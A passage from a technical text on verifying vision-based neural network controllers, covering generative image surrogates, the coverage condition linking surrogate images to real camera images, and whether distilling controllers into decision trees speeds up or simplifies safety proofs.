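The second surrogate produced the most accurate images, but the controller's actions were almost as wrong with them as with the GAN's images. Training the surrogate on the controller's actions corrected this, but it also ties the surrogate to that controller. A surrogate that works for the original network may therefore lead to wrong conclusions when used in a proof about the network's replacement.

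Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state a condition under which the proof would carry over to the real camera. For every state x and environment e, some w must satisfy

‖camera(x, e) − r(x, w)‖ ≤ ε.

Every real image must lie within a distance ε of one that the surrogate can produce. If the verifier covers all images within ε of the generated ones, it also covers every real image. A larger ε makes this condition easier to meet but the proof harder, because the verifier must then cover many images that no camera would record.

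To test the condition, Ma and colleagues took real images outside the training set and searched for the w that reproduced each one best. The error fell quickly as they gave the surrogate more extra numbers. The search may miss the best w, so the measured error can overstate the surrogate's true error. However, they report average errors, and the condition requires a limit for every image. One of their four test systems was a physical model car in a miniature city. They adapted a simulator-trained surrogate to it using only 400 hand-labelled photographs.

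Another option is to check the final guarantee against new data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes building a model of perception from sample runs, proving safety for that model, and validating the guarantee in a separate deployment setting. Like the conformal bounds in Section 8, this method gives statistical evidence about the camera rather than certainty.

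### Is the tree still needed?

Distilling a network into a tree may seem pointless if a verifier can handle the whole network from image to action. The perception module needs verifying either way, and it seems to be the harder part. Akinwande and colleagues tried three perception networks with the same surrogate and braking network, giving each 10 GPU-hours. They proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a much larger network of another type, although the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. Replacing the braking network with a tree would not remove this difficulty.

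The distilled tree is also only an approximation of the network. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the tree is the policy that will run, but the tree may drive worse than the network, especially if its features leave out something the network uses (Section 2).

The tree's advantages are clearest when the policy has to change. Suppose a verifier has bounded the module's distance estimate in every cell, over every image the surrogate can produce. These bounds are a perception contract, proved for the surrogate. Comparing them with the tree's thresholds shows which actions are possible in each cell. If the proof fails and an engineer moves a threshold, the bounds remain valid because neither the module nor the surrogate has changed. The verifier only has to rerun the fast part of the proof. After retraining a network that maps images directly to actions, the verifier would have to rerun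 the slow part too.

However, separate bounds don't record which state in the cell goes with which estimate. This is one of the errors that Cai and colleagues removed by analysing everything together. An engineer might need smaller cells, and therefore more computation at the start, to get a proof this way.

Inspecting a tree can also reveal faults outside the property being proved, such as the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle (Section 4), so whole-network verification can't replace inspection.

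The evidence that trees speed up verification is mixed, and it comes from controllers that receive the state directly. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converted such networks into trees that make exactly the same decisions. Verification became up to 21 times faster on mountain car but at most twice as fast on cart-pole. With images, the gain for the whole loop would probably be smaller, because the tree replaces only the part after perception.

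A tree is hard to justify for a small system that will never change and needs only one proof, because engineers can already verify the whole network. A tree makes more sense if they expect to revise the control rules or need to explain them. They should still verify the perception module, since the tree can't replace that step.

Nobody appears to have published a proof that covers both a perception network and a distilled tree. The taxiing system comes close, but its perception network feeds a one-line steering formula rather than a tree. The racing car in Section 8 had a three-node tree, but the proof used statistical bounds in place of its perception network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combines a controller that has finitely many inputs and actions with a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental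 condition. A small tree would fit that framework, but the proof would still use a model of the perception network's errors instead of the network itself.

The braking benchmark would be a good place to try a distilled tree. Its second network has only two inputs, the estimated distance and the speed, but about 122,000 parameters, more than the 98,000 in the convolutional perception network. VIPER could distil this second network into a tree over those two named quantities, leaving the surrogate and perception network unchanged. Running the same verifier on both versions would show how much computation the tree saves and how many cells can no longer be proved safe.
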